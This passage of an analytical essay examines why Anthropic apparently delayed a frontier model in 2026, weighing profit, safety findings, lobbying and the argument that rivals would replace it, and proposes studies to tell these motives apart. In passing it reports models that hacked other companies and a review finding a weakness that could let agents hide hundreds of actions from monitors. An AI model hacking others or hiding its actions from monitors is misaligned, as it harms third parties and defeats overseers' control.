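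But a company that has just raised 81 billion dollars can more easily afford to wait. Its new shareholders may also worry more about a disaster than about a late model. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 15.9 per cent to 106.45 dollars on the day of the announcement. We cannot tell from one day's trading how much of this rise, if any, came from the delay. Still, the news did not cause a rush to sell, and a chief executive who foresaw that reaction might have announced the delay for profit alone.

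Safety problems could also explain the delay, even though there was no incident. Anthropic had admitted in August that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, and that some flawed tasks escaped its checks. By the end of November it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. A leader who had sincerely believed the risk was low might change his mind after such discoveries, and would then delay regardless of what Google was doing.

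A third possible cause of the delay is that Amodei hoped for a law. The essay that announced the delay also set out his legislative proposals, a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. A chief executive who asks politicians to slow his whole industry is more convincing if he has already slowed his own company. Someone who correctly believed that rivals would take his company's place if it slowed down would have reason to do this, because a law would slow them too. So would someone who hoped to shape the law in his own company's favour.

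More sceptical explanations were already circulating in September. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article by The Conversation, suggests that a slowdown could put off strict legislation, shut out smaller competitors and let overstretched companies concentrate on profit. It adds that a safety pause could give companies a convenient public explanation for a plateau in performance, as good training data is getting harder to find. The suggestion of a plateau is the easiest to check, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed counts against it. However, that estimate covers only well-specified tasks and relies partly on interviews with Anthropic's staff.

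These causes may all have contributed. A delay that pleased shareholders, fixed real weaknesses and impressed Congress would have appealed to a leader with any of the motives in the table. We could infer more about the leader's motives if the delay had otherwise been bad for the company.

### Did a rival take Anthropic's place?

The replacement argument would gain support if a rival did the harm that Anthropic had avoided, and did it because Anthropic held back. Google's launch of Neon is not an example, because it came 12 days before the announcement. Google might have heard rumours, but a model takes months to build, so Google must have settled most of its plans long before. The absence of Anthropic's model also cannot have left a gap for Neon to fill in November, because Anthropic had meant only to start training the model that month and it would have reached customers months later.

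In the formula for harms that add up, h − (r − s)·k, s is the chance that a rival acts even if the first company goes ahead. Google launched Neon when it had no public sign of a delay at Anthropic, which suggests that s was close to one. The difference between r and s was then close to zero, and Anthropic's delay did not cause any replacement.

Some people think sales figures show that Google gained from the delay. Zonebourse (2026) reports data from OpenRouter, a platform where developers can choose among several hundred AI models. One Sunday, OpenRouter's users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of their spending on the two companies.

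That change was measured on one day and one platform. OpenRouter's users can easily switch between models, and many may have been trying a new one that cost 25 per cent less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Large companies had not switched in the same way. Anthropic still received 55 per cent of what they spent on direct access to AI models and Google received 9 per cent, according to Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic.

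A rival replaces Anthropic in the sense that matters here only if it trains or releases something about as dangerous. Even a lasting loss of customers would not prove that this had happened, and a leader who thinks it would has confused the company's interests with the world's. If Google sells a well-guarded model to people who used to buy from Anthropic, Anthropic loses revenue, but nobody has done the harm it was trying to avoid.

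OpenAI's pauses offer no clear case of replacement either. Anthropic also halted some of its own work during the summer pause, and OpenAI then released Astra after what it called its largest training run yet. OpenAI's president called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). We do not know how much earlier Astra would have appeared without the delay, because OpenAI had not published a release date.

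An earlier delay looks more like a case in which a rival released what another developer had held back. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Claude reached the public in March 2023, so without the delay it might have appeared in about September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and became the best-known company in the field. If that estimate is right, Anthropic's six-month delay kept chatbots of this kind from the public for a little over two months.

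OpenAI was already working on its own models and would probably have released ChatGPT anyway. Anthropic therefore gave up the chance to be first without preventing much, as the replacement argument predicts. But waiting did have an effect, of two months, and a leader who assumed it would have none would have been wrong.

### Studies that could separate the motives

A single delay will always have several explanations, so researchers need to compare many decisions. They could collect the release date of every frontier model since 2023 and the time each company spent on safety tests, then check whether tests become shorter after a rival's launch. Developers publish some of this data in the reports that accompany their models, and outside testers could supply more. The companies would have to agree on when testing starts, since a developer can make its tests look longer by counting early experiments.

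Such a study would be more informative about competition than about excuses. A developer that cuts its tests short, like a lenient emissions inspector, may fear losing revenue or may tell itself that the harm will happen anyway. Companies also anticipate one another, so a developer that expects a rival's model next week may shorten its tests before the rival launches.

There are also few companies to study. Imagine that five developers have each released four models, which makes 20 releases. Releases by the same company tend to resemble one another, and statisticians estimate how many independent cases they are worth with

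n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of releases, m is the number per company and ρ is the correlation between releases by the same company. If ρ is 0.5, the 20 releases tell us about as much about the industry's average as eight independent ones would.

Shared shocks further reduce the number of independent cases. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted the investigation in which Anthropic discovered its own incidents, so a single event lay behind both companies' pauses. Someone who only counted pauses would see the two companies slow down at about the same time and might conclude that each was encouraging the other. Researchers usually handle this problem by finding a comparison group that the shock did not reach. But that summer and autumn, Google and Meta also reported that their models had hacked other companies, which left hardly any frontier developers to compare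 with.

A second study would compare the length of each pause with the company's lead at the time. This could separate the excuse from an honest belief in replacement, because an honest leader should keep short pauses when its lead shrinks and cut long ones only to the length of the lead. Researchers would need the start and end of every pause, and would have to choose a measure of the lead beforehand. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text and which OpenAI has proposed to publish regularly. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

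The biggest flaw in that study is that it has too few cases. The table of 2026 pauses lists only five, from two companies, and leaves out every proposed pause that leaders rejected. Outside evaluators with access to a company could keep a confidential list of such proposals and publish only the totals. These evaluators can find things that companies overlook. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

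Surveys of staff could overcome both the small number of companies and the shocks they share. Researchers would describe a model that has failed a safety test and ask employees of several developers whether their company should go ahead with it. They would randomly vary the size of the company's lead, whether its rivals have paused, and whether a law binds everyone. All the employees would have lived through the same incidents, so only these details could explain a consistent difference between the groups.

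As in the imagined experiment with AI staff, one version of the scenario should replace the rival with something that makes restraint equally useless, such as thieves who have already copied the model. The main flaw is that respondents only say what they would do. In the Swedish donation experiment, the benefit to the charity influenced people less than half as much when the money was real as when it was hypothetical. Employees also do not make the final decision, and those who answer may want to make their company look good.

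Court documents are the best source on the people who actually make these decisions. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over board minutes, private messages and forecasts of its rivals' release dates. Researchers could compare what leaders privately expected of their rivals with what they said publicly that month. To guard against bias, they could ask readers to rate the private documents without telling them what the leader had said publicly or whether the company later paused. Anthropic's share prospectus might also help, since a company that sells shares has to describe the main risks to its business, including pressure from competitors.

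This evidence becomes public years late, and only from companies that end up in court. As in the trial over OpenAI's founding purpose, lawyers choose what the judge sees, and leaders who expect a lawsuit may be careful about what they write. Still, a private forecast that contradicts a leader's public claims about his rivals would be much better evidence of a replacement excuse than release dates are.
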